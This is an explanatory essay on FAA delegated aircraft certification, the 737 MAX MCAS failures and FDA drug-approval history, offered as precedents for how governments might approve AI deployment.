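# Delegated aircraft certification and company-run drug trials as precedents for approving AI deployment

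## The four jobs in approving a dangerous product

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can put a new airliner into service, and from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine. Both agencies get most of their information from the companies they regulate, which run most of the tests on their own products. FDA staff judge the results of drug trials themselves, but the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer decide, on the agency's behalf, whether much of their employer's design meets the rules. The FAA's practice drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. People who want powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems to require government approval have pointed to both agencies as models.

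### Who does what

Approving a dangerous product involves four jobs: setting the requirement, for instance that a drug must be effective as well as safe; producing the evidence, mostly by running tests; finding whether the evidence meets the requirement; and deciding on release. The law can give each job to a different party, and each can go wrong separately. A company may test honestly against a requirement that is too weak, or a good requirement may fail because the person making the finding does not understand the evidence. The complaint that an industry "regulates itself" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which of the four jobs the industry does.

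Aviation law makes the applicant responsible for showing that a design complies and the FAA responsible for finding that it does. After the crashes, the US Secretary of Transportation appointed a special committee to review the FAA's aircraft certification process, and the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) sets out the sequence. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on its design and applies. The FAA then sets the certification basis, the list of regulations the design must meet, and adds special conditions where existing rules don't cover a novel feature. The two sides agree on a plan for showing compliance. The manufacturer carries out the analyses, laboratory tests and flight tests, then signs a statement that it has complied. FAA staff, or people the FAA has authorised, make the compliance findings, which are formal judgements that the evidence shows a requirement has been met.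 FAA pilots also fly their own tests to check the manufacturer's data. If all is in order, the FAA issues a type certificate, its approval of the design. Each aircraft built then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely.

A drug follows a similar path until the judgement stage. The company, or sponsor, studies dose and toxicity, runs several phases of trials in patients and files the results with its application. A team of FDA experts then has six to ten months to decide, with wide latitude to investigate what the company has reported, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI that describes both agencies' procedures.

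| Job | Aircraft (FAA) | Drugs (FDA) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | The FAA, which often starts from the manufacturer's proposal for the certification basis | Congress, by statute; the FDA works out the detail |
| Producing the evidence | The manufacturer | The sponsor |
| Finding whether the evidence meets the requirement | FAA staff, or authorised people who may be the manufacturer's own employees | FDA reviewers |
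| Deciding on release | The FAA for the design; the FAA or authorised employees for each finished aircraft | The FDA |

A sponsor's scientists can argue that a trial succeeded, but FDA employees decide whether it did. For aircraft, the best-known figure on delegation is from Elwell (2019), *FAA Aviation Certification*, in which the FAA's then deputy administrator told Congress that the agency delegates about 94% of the work in the stage it calls analysis and testing. Elwell described this work as lower-risk and routine, and said the FAA keeps the other stages to itself, identifying the standards and making all key and final decisions.

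Running the tests is the manufacturer's own legal duty, so the FAA could not have delegated it. The delegated 94% must therefore consist largely of checking and judging, that is, of making findings. The figure is a share of the work and doesn't show how much of the risk was delegated. The Special Committee lists exemptions, special conditions and the approval of new or unproven technology among the functions that only the government can perform.

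Delegation also extends to the release of individual aircraft. Employees whom the FAA has authorised may inspect a finished aircraft and issue its airworthiness certificate, and they then send the paperwork to the agency.

### The dispute over "self-certification"

The FAA objects to the word "self-certification". It states on its aircraft certification page that it has "never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". Elwell, then acting head of the agency, told senators in March 2019, "We do not allow self-certification of any kind" (BloombergQuint, *Senators Zero In on Boeing Safety Feature Linked to Twin Crashes*). He repeated the denial that May in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), a statement to a House committee.

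Others call the process self-certification. In an article carried by Skift (2013), a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board warned of "a slide toward industry self-certification". Roll Call's *FAA administrator defends decisions on Boeing 737 Max* (2019), a report on Elwell's appearance before a Senate subcommittee, said the agency's process lets manufacturers "self-certify compliance". The disagreement continued in July 2026, when the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft "under FAA oversight", and the Associated Press reported the decision under the headline *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

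The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. The FAA's case is a legal one, which Elias (2021) explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a Congressional Research Service report. The FAA treats a company's employees as legally distinct from the company while they perform a delegated function. It can withdraw their authority at any time and reconsider, change or reverse what they have done. A finding that a Boeing engineer makes under this authority therefore legally counts as made on the FAA's behalf.

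Critics focus on who employs the engineer and who chose that engineer for the task. The former safety board chairman objected to a 2005 rule that let qualifying manufacturers choose the experts, but had little quarrel with the older system, in which the agency selected and supervised them, even if they worked for a manufacturer. Critics also point to how much companies approve internally. POGO's *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*, from a group that campaigns on government accountability, quotes a 2015 finding by the Transportation Department's inspector general that one manufacturer "approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for all of its own aircraft".

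Self-certification means that the manufacturer makes the finding that its own product meets the requirement. Under delegation, a regulator authorises someone else to make findings in its name but keeps legal responsibility. The FAA uses delegation. When the delegate works for the manufacturer, this can come close to self-certification in practice. How close depends on how often the FAA reviews its delegates' decisions, because the power to reverse findings offers little protection if the agency seldom reads them. Company-run drug trials differ from both because the sponsor produces the evidence but has no authority to find it good enough.

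### How the two regimes arose

Delegation in aviation grew over some eighty years. According to Elias, private individuals were already helping federal agencies examine and test aircraft in the 1920s. In the 1940s the government began appointing designees, including engineers and inspectors employed by manufacturers, to approve certain items. The FAA inherited the practice when it was created in 1958 and extended it to organisations in the 1980s. In 2005 it set up the present programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit inside a company makes findings on the FAA's behalf.

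The FAA has delegated mainly because it is short of staff. The Special Committee counted about 7,500 designees against some 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service, and Elwell estimated that doing without delegation would take 10,000 engineers and $1.8 billion. The committee also heard that engineers who leave industry for the regulator lose touch with the newest technology. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* notes that other US agencies delegate too, for example by letting slaughterhouse employees take over parts of hog inspection. It finds that delegation is more likely to fail when the company has reason to withhold information, the subject is technically complex, the agency is short of staff, or the company has political influence. Technical complexity and short staffing are a problem for the FAA's argument because they are its reasons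 for delegating and also make the delegates hard to supervise.

Drug regulation developed in the opposite direction, with the government taking over jobs that companies had done alone. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections, as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity, and no law required a test. Massengill sent out 633 shipments, and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. FDA inspectors recovered most of the stock, but they had legal grounds to seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which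 implied that it contained alcohol, rather than a "solution".

Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. According to the FDA's own history, the Act required manufacturers to prove to the agency that a drug was safe before selling it. But a company could start selling 60 days after filing its application unless the FDA objected, as Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago*. The law now set a requirement, and an official could find that the evidence fell short, but the drug could go on sale if the official did nothing.

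Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for morning sickness, exposed the weakness of that default. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when the application reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer. Kelsey judged the company's data incomplete and kept refusing approval despite pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to link the drug to severe birth defects. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the worldwide toll at more than ten thousand. The United States escaped most of the harm, though by 1962 some 20,000 American patients had taken thalidomide in an unregulated trial. Companies at the time routinely sent doctors new medicines to try on patients.

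The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 changed three of the four jobs. They required drugs to be effective as well as safe. They specified that the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled clinical investigations" by qualified experts. They also reversed the default on release, giving the FDA 180 days to evaluate an application and forbidding sale until the agency approved the drug. Companies still ran the trials. Kelsey had also worked from data the company submitted, and the protection came from having someone outside the company who could judge that data insufficient.

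### The same jobs in AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, in which the developer runs a learning procedure over very large amounts of data. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, that determines how the model responds. Frontier models are among the most capable at a given time. Because no engineer writes out a model's behaviour line by line, developers have to test a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Such a test is called an evaluation. It may be as simple as a long multiple-choice exam, or it may probe whether the model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, or whether users can trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Deployment means putting the model to use, usually by releasing it to the public or to business customers. It also includes internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model inside the company before or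 without any public release.

An AI developer largely does all four jobs itself. It sets the requirement in a safety framework, which is its own published set of rules on which risks to test for and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. It then runs the evaluations, interprets the results, and decides whether to release the model. *Certified Safe* compared the American situation in 2024 with that of drug makers in the 1930s, because any testing before release was voluntary. Parts of the process now involve new laws and outside testers, and the comparison was always loose, since Massengill did no safety tests and the leading AI developers do many. The comparison better fits the decision to release, which still lies mainly with the company that stands to profit.

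*Certified Safe* argues for what it calls approval regulation, in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. It counts both the FAA and the FDA as examples and bases its own scheme mainly on the type certificate. Grouping the two agencies together leaves open who would judge whether a product is safe. If a government copied the FDA, it would need enough staff of its own to judge evaluations of systems that few people outside the developers know well. If it copied the FAA, it could draw on the expertise of the developers' employees, but the developers would have a large stake in the result. Either way, somebody would first have to write requirements definite enough to test a model against. We therefore have to work out what AI regulation can borrow from aircraft and drugs one job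 at a time, starting with how each agency's arrangement works in practice.

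## How the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees make its findings

The FAA usually takes five to eight years to certify a new aircraft design. The manufacturer does most of the work, and some of its employees also do part of the FAA's job. The table shows who does each main step, based on the Special Committee's account.

| Step | What the applicant does | What a delegate may do | What the FAA keeps |
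|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Briefs the FAA on the design and applies | – | Assigns a team to the project |
| Certification basis | Proposes which rules should apply | – | Decides which rules apply, writes special conditions and grants exemptions |
| Certification plans | Sets out how it will show compliance | Accept some plans, where the FAA allows it | Decides which plans to handle itself |
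| Tests and analyses | Builds the test articles, runs the tests and does the calculations | Check that a test article matches the design; witness tests | Flies its own tests and can watch any others |
| Compliance findings | Signs a statement that it has complied | Make the findings in delegated areas | Makes the findings in the areas it has retained |
| Type certificate | – | – | Holds a final review and issues the certificate |

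A manufacturer must meet the rules in force on the day it applies, although the unchanged parts of an existing aircraft can usually stay under older rules. Someone must inspect each test article before the test, because a good result is weak evidence about the design if the article differs from the drawings.

The applicant must show that its design complies with the regulations, and the FAA must find that it does, so the burden of proof is on the applicant. The FAA can withhold a certificate without proving that the design is dangerous. Delegation leaves that burden in place but lets the applicant's own employees make findings for the FAA. One Boeing engineer can produce an analysis showing that a part is strong enough, and another Boeing engineer can find, on the FAA's behalf, that the analysis satisfies the regulation. No regulation requires an FAA employee to take part in every finding.

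### The unit inside the company

A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 44702(d), lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and even the issuing of the certificate, to a qualified private person, which can be a company. According to Elias, an FAA advisory committee recommended in 1998 that companies receive broad authority of this kind. The FAA adopted the idea in an October 2005 rule that created the ODA programme. Companies with older forms of authority had to switch to it by November 2009.

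Under an ODA, the FAA gives its authority to the company, the ODA holder, which forms the unit from its own employees. The FAA now calls these employees unit members, but they were called authorized representatives while Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX. The unit works from an FAA-approved procedures manual. Its administrator must be a full-time employee of the company with at least five years' experience working with the FAA on similar projects, and its engineers need eight years' engineering experience. The FAA oversees the appointment process but does not pick the members, and Boeing appoints and manages its own.

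The company also pays them, just as manufacturers paid many of the designated engineering representatives who did this work under the older system. The manufacturer had usually nominated those engineers, too. The difference was that the FAA appointed each engineer itself and assigned an FAA adviser to watch and rate the engineer's work.

An engineer in an ODA unit answers to managers inside the company. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes Boeing's managers and advisers as a buffer between these engineers and the FAA's technical experts. The FAA wanted this buffer partly because its experts were getting too many questions. An international panel that reviewed the 737 MAX certification found that the engineers could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly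 only to understand a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented, and concluded that this kept them from raising concerns freely. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both ODA and the earlier system told *The Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they stopped deciding as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

To protect unit members, the rules say the company must give them enough authority to do the job, keep other duties from interfering with it and shield them from pressure over budgets and schedules. The required safeguards include an online tool for reporting problems anonymously. The Special Committee judged that such controls secured independent decisions but conceded that commercial and safety priorities could still conflict. The House committee concluded that Boeing's representatives had not been able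 to act independently on the 737 MAX, citing, among other evidence, an internal Boeing survey about pressure.

### Choosing what to delegate

The FAA set up the ODA programme to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs so that its own staff could deal with new or safety-critical ones. Except for functions that only the government can perform, FAA staff consider how much harm noncompliance could do, how complicated the requirement is and how much they trust the company. Under the FAA's internal instructions, its own involvement is less valuable when it trusts a capable delegate and more valuable when the delegate is inexperienced.

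FAA staff base this choice largely on what the manufacturer tells them early in the project. They review the company's description of what is new and reach their own view, but no regulation requires the company to disclose the assumptions behind its design. The Special Committee found that critical assumptions do come up in practice, when the two sides discuss how the company will show compliance. But if a company presents a new feature as a small extension of an old one, the FAA may still delegate a finding that it would otherwise have kept.

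As a project goes on and FAA staff become comfortable with the design, they normally hand over more items to the company, as they did on the 737 MAX. This saves effort if the design is settled. But if the company later makes a significant change, its own employees may already be responsible for the finding.

### The scale of delegation

In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. This figure comes from FAA data that the Transportation Department's inspector general published after the crashes and that the House committee quotes. Like Elwell's similar figure, it doesn't account for how much risk each activity carried.

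By Elias's count, only 13 of the roughly 1,600 manufacturers that the FAA's certification service oversees could carry out type certification under an ODA in March 2021. Besides type certification, Boeing could act for the FAA on production and on the airworthiness of individual aircraft.

When the Special Committee reported in January 2020, Boeing's unit had 1,399 members, 1,004 of them in engineering and 395 in manufacturing. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 employees, depending on the count. About 24 of these were engineers, or roughly one for every 42 of Boeing's engineering members.

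That ratio somewhat understates the oversight. Many unit members did routine work that a specialist didn't need to recheck, and FAA experts from other offices helped supervise the unit. But the same two dozen engineers also had to make the findings the FAA had kept for itself. The international panel counted only six senior engineers among them. It also noted that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little airworthiness experience.

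### The case for delegation

The FAA's shortage of staff matters because its workload is large. Between 2013 and 2017 its certification service issued more than 4,000 approvals for modifications to existing designs and more than 10,000 for makers of parts, while also overseeing aircraft already in service. In its reply to a critical audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), the agency wrote that American aircraft production and repair "would be unacceptably delayed" without the ODA programme. Congress told the FAA in both 2012 and 2018 to delegate more. Canada and the European Union also use forms of delegation.

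Supporters also argue that delegation makes flying safer. An FAA engineer who doesn't have to check a familiar seat fitting can spend the day on an unfamiliar flight control, and the manufacturer's employee who checks the fitting instead probably knows more about it. This argument is sound as long as the FAA spends the time it saves on the riskier items.

Supporters most often cite the safety record. Deaths on US air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. This record rules out the idea that delegation makes aircraft generally unsafe, but it is weak evidence for the ODA programme in particular, which was fully in force for less than half of that period. The rate also reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, and it leaves out both 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

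### Judging the people instead of the aircraft

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) that the FAA delegates because it cannot judge advanced aircraft well enough without the manufacturers' engineers, and that more money would not change this. The agency therefore assesses the people who build the aeroplanes rather than the aeroplanes themselves.

The argument starts from the gap between a written rule and a real test. A jet engine has to withstand bird strikes, so testers run one at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The FAA sets the bird's speed at 200 knots, roughly the speed of an airliner at take-off or landing. Critics have objected that aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude, and that the test should be as hard as possible. The FAA replies that 200 knots is harder on the engine because of how much of the bird each fan blade slices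 off and the angle of impact. The Airline Pilots Association doubts this. People can also disagree about which part of the engine is most vulnerable, since that depends on the design of the blades.

The text of the regulation cannot settle such questions, which call for judgement. Downer argues that good judgement depends on tacit knowledge, the kind people acquire by working closely with a technology and can't fully write down. The manufacturer's engineers have this knowledge, and the regulator's staff mostly don't. So the FAA replaces a technical question it can't answer, whether the design is safe, with a social question it can answer, whether these engineers deserve its trust.

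Downer's best evidence is an internal FAA review from 1989. It found that staff had delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because they did not know the system well enough to contribute to the tests or check the results. The FAA branches that dealt with advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95% of test plans, while those that dealt with more familiar subjects, such as aircraft structures, delegated the least. This is the reverse of the FAA's stated policy of delegating routine work and keeping new work for its own staff.

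Between 1980 and 1992 the number of designees in the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330%, while FAA certification staff grew by only 31%. These figures are old, and they don't show that the problem was unavoidable. An agency that had hired more software specialists in the 1980s might have understood the 747-400 better. Still, even a modest version of Downer's argument raises a problem for the ODA programme. If the FAA's real safeguard is its ability to pick trustworthy engineers, the 2005 rule removed much of that safeguard by letting the company pick them. The FAA now has to judge whether Boeing is good at choosing engineers who will stand up to the company.

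In a later book, *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024), he argues that the practices that make airliners so reliable are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people assume.

### Warnings before the crashes

The Transportation Department's inspector general began criticising the FAA's supervision of ODA companies soon after the programme came fully into force. A June 2011 audit called for closer monitoring of the companies' delegates and better training for FAA engineers. That November, in a list of the department's main challenges for fiscal year 2012, the inspector general added that some FAA offices were failing to track or deal with delegates who performed poorly. A further report in 2012, which *Regulatory Capture at the FAA* quotes, found that managers at FAA headquarters had "not always supported" employees who tried to hold Boeing accountable, a problem that more staff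 or expertise would not have solved.

In January 2013 lithium batteries caught fire or overheated on two Boeing 787s, a new model that Boeing had developed under the ODA programme. One, a Japan Airlines flight, had just landed in Boston. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide for three and a half months, until Boeing enclosed the battery in a box that could contain a fire.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Boston fire and concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had failed to consider the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and that the FAA had not noticed the omission when it reviewed the assessment. The House committee treats the case as a failure of oversight under the ODA programme, but accepts that the programme doesn't explain everything that went wrong with the 787. Government staff reviewed the assessment of a new and safety-critical component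 and still missed the flaw. Keeping a finding inside the agency therefore helps only if somebody there knows enough to question the company's reasoning.

The 2015 audit examined how the FAA supervised six ODA companies, including Boeing. FAA teams relied on an annual checklist and a larger audit every two years. About half of the 123 problems the teams had recorded at five of the companies were minor paperwork errors. One company had used its marketing name instead of its official name on a technical document. In another case, the FAA and the company took more than a year to resolve a complaint about informal notes left in a project folder.

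More serious work went undone in the meantime. The Office of Inspector General found that 70 of the 159 FAA inspectors and engineers on these teams had not completed their minimum number of inspections in fiscal year 2014. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing delegates and had reviewed the work of nine, though an adequate sample was almost 60. Another 411 delegates worked at outside suppliers' plants, and the FAA had reviewed 16 of them. With so few reviews, the FAA had little chance of learning which findings to reverse. Its staffing model also left out the Boeing office, so the agency could not say whether its largest oversight team was large enough.

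There were also signs of pressure on the delegates. Four of the companies' internal audits recorded employees' concerns about the pressure, and FAA offices had no consistent way to follow up on them. At Boeing, FAA investigators found that some employees who were supposed to represent the agency had been representing the company. A settlement between the FAA and Boeing took effect in January 2016. It covered 13 enforcement cases on many subjects and barred the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA from advocating for the company.

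Critics disagreed about the remedy. The inspector general, like the industry, wanted the FAA to check individual projects less closely and instead examine whether each company had sound systems and competent people, while staying directly involved in the riskiest work. The FAA agreed to develop tools for this by March 2017. But in February 2017 three unions representing FAA staff warned that a planned reorganisation along these lines would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They argued that audits after certification were unlikely to catch an unsafe design, and that the aircraft could already be carrying passengers by then.

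The unions had their members' jobs to defend, but they identified a real weakness in auditing a company's systems. A company can follow every procedure in its manual and still make a wrong finding, and an audit of its procedures will not reveal the error. The inspector general's figures show that the FAA was not reliably checking individual work either. The FAA went ahead with the reorganisation in July 2017, four months after certifying the 737 MAX.

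## How the 737 MAX flight software passed certification

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, five years after Boeing applied. In both of the aircraft's later crashes, new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave it false readings. Engineers, test pilots and training specialists at Boeing and the FAA had dealt with MCAS before the aircraft carried passengers. Several of them had a chance to stop it, and later investigations have established fairly well why nobody did.

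### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. To compete with Airbus's A320neo, Boeing gave it larger, more efficient engines, which sit higher and further forward than the old ones. When the nose points steeply upwards, the engine casings generate lift and tend to push it up further. Unless something counteracts this, the control column gets easier to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall, the point at which the wings stop producing enough lift. FAA rules require the column to get harder to pull as the aircraft nears a stall.

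Boeing's solution was MCAS, a function of the flight control computer that pushed the nose down without any command from the pilot. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. According to the Special Committee, MCAS activated only when the pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was abnormally high.

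The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on only one. If that sensor wrongly registered a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight and could do so again after the pilot corrected it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

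The Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain didn't mention this in his log entry, so the pilots who flew the aircraft the next day had no warning.

### Presenting MCAS as part of an old system

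In January 2012 Boeing applied to amend the existing 737 type certificate instead of asking for a new one, so the FAA would examine only what had changed and what the changes affected. Boeing's list of significant changes had twelve entries, including a longer nose landing gear and a reshaped tail cone. MCAS had no entry of its own and came under "system revisions".

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to people outside the company as an addition to the Speed Trim System, which older 737s already had. In their minutes, they warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, a Boeing employee who made findings for the FAA, agreed to the plan. The House committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA about it.

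Describing MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System made it look familiar, and therefore a better candidate for delegation. The description was not false, since both systems move the stabilizer automatically, and the Special Committee also called MCAS an extension of the older system in 2020. But someone acting for the FAA had good reason to object, because the plan was meant to reduce the agency's scrutiny.

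Boeing also stood to lose a lot of money if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft in that case. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on Southwest's aircraft alone. In 2013 managers turned down an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed indicator like the one on the 787, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

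The Special Committee asked a range of experts whether applying for a new type certificate would have produced a safer aircraft, and all said no. That is plausible for MCAS, which counted as a change and so was open to examination with or without a new certificate. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the international Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) panel, found a weakness in the FAA's procedure for changed aircraft, which the agency had followed. The procedure worked for separate changes but didn't adequately cover how changes add up, how systems interact or how pilots cope with them.

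Amending the old certificate helped Boeing keep an older standard of cockpit warnings. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. When setting the certification requirements, the FAA itself decided not to require one on the 737 MAX. It accepted Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and too expensive. The House committee thinks such a system might have reduced the confusion in the cockpits of both planes that crashed.

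### How serious a failure would be

Aircraft engineers base a system's required reliability on how much harm its failure could do. In a functional hazard assessment, the manufacturer classifies each possible failure by severity, and each class has a maximum allowed probability. Engineers then examine how each component might fail and use a diagram called a fault tree to calculate the probability of a dangerous outcome. The table shows the three most severe classes.

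| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A significantly smaller safety margin and more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A much smaller safety margin and a crew too overloaded to work reliably; a few people may suffer serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

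For a fleet of 4,800 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year (14.4 million hours in total), these limits would allow 144 failures a year of any one type of major failure, but only one in about 70 years of any one type of catastrophic failure. Under FAA guidance, no single fault may cause a catastrophe either, however unlikely the fault is. A failure's class therefore helps determine whether a system may depend on one sensor.

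Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme manoeuvres. According to the Special Committee, the assessment treated it as less dangerous than a runaway stabilizer, a fault pilots already train for in which the stabilizer keeps moving by itself. The committee also explains that engineers analyse failures more thoroughly when they expect them to be more severe. The lower classification therefore meant less analysis, as well as a looser limit on how often the failure could occur.

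The classification depended on how pilots would respond, and Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that they would react within four seconds. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a flight simulator and found the result "catastrophic". This called for more tests. One slow response doesn't establish how fast pilots generally react, but a test pilot is unlikely to be much slower than an ordinary airline crew.

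At least six internal Boeing documents repeated the finding between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that any of these representatives informed the FAA. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of sharing the documents with the agency, and that no rule required it to.

Later evidence, though from a very small sample, also suggests that four seconds was too short. A whistleblower told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation about an informal test with three crews in a simulator of the previous 737, which had no MCAS. All three crews recovered from a runaway stabilizer, but they took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify it and between 49 and 62 seconds to finish correcting it.

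If pilots realistically need 10 seconds to respond, an unwanted MCAS activation should have been classified as catastrophic, and Boeing could not have let MCAS rely on one sensor. In May 2019 Elwell, then running the FAA, acknowledged to the House committee that MCAS should have been classified as safety-critical.

### The 2016 redesign

Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. During flight testing in 2016, it found that the aircraft also needed MCAS near a stall at low speed. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed and has to move further, so Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The programme's general manager and chief project engineer approved the redesign that March.

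Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after MCAS's authority increased fourfold, although the increase was an obvious reason to reassess the hazards. The JATR panel found that the hazard assessment had not kept up with the changes to MCAS and that nobody had evaluated their possible effects in the cockpit. The documents were so long and fragmented that the panel struggled to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

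Boeing's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, later told House investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond.

Others at Boeing had noticed some of these problems. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, an authorized representative raised concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings, which later contributed to both crashes. Colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted the concerns, and the representative didn't take them to the FAA. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could end up with the aircraft badly out of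 trim, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training agreed, and they did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the approval. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted that pilots could move from the previous 737 to the MAX with only computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours.

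Boeing says it disclosed MCAS, including the low-speed version, and that FAA staff saw it work during certification flights. A timeline of the certification compiled by the Department of Transportation's inspector general's office (OIG, 2020) partly supports this. Courthouse News reports from the timeline that FAA staff in the flight tests knew about the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. According to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes, including the much greater ability to lower the nose. Seeing MCAS work properly on a test flight reveals little about what happens when it fails, and the engineers who needed to judge that had an out-of-date description.

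### What Boeing's employees were approving by then

While the design was changing, the FAA was delegating more of the certification. In 2013 Boeing's ODA unit was responsible for 28 of the 87 plans for showing compliance, and by November 2016 it was responsible for 79 of 91. Negroni's *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max* notes this rise from about a third to almost 90%, citing the inspector general's charts. The Special Committee gives a slightly different starting count, 35 of 93 plans, but describes the same trend.

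The FAA retained responsibility for the flight controls, including MCAS, through several years of design review before delegating them. This is important to the Special Committee's defence because it shows that the agency did not accept MCAS without scrutiny at the start. But much of that review took place before March 2016 and concerned the weaker version of MCAS, so the agency's confidence in that design was not a good reason to delegate findings about the new one.

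The FAA's Boeing office was also poorly equipped to notice the difference. It was short of staff, and the JATR panel found that some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft.

In 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Of those who replied, 39% said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. The FAA depends on these representatives to say no to their employer when necessary, and the survey suggests that many of them found this difficult. The results don't show that pressure changed any finding about MCAS, and employees with a complaint may have been more likely to reply.

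The approved design included a cockpit alert that warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017, after certification, Boeing told its software supplier that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had tested the software in 2015 without noticing the defect. Boeing decided to postpone the fix until 2020, and an authorized representative agreed.

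By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but without it these aircraft did not match their approved design.

### Why the aircraft kept flying after the first crash

On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should handle a runaway stabilizer. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later, after they asked about it.

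In December Boeing told the FAA that it had not redone its failure assessments after the 2016 redesign. It had also never used a simulator to test the combinations of failures that could set off MCAS by mistake. Boeing had left out of its analysis a scenario in which the first sensor failed and the second then gave false readings, because it considered that sequence extremely improbable. It had nonetheless judged that a slow response by the pilots could be catastrophic.

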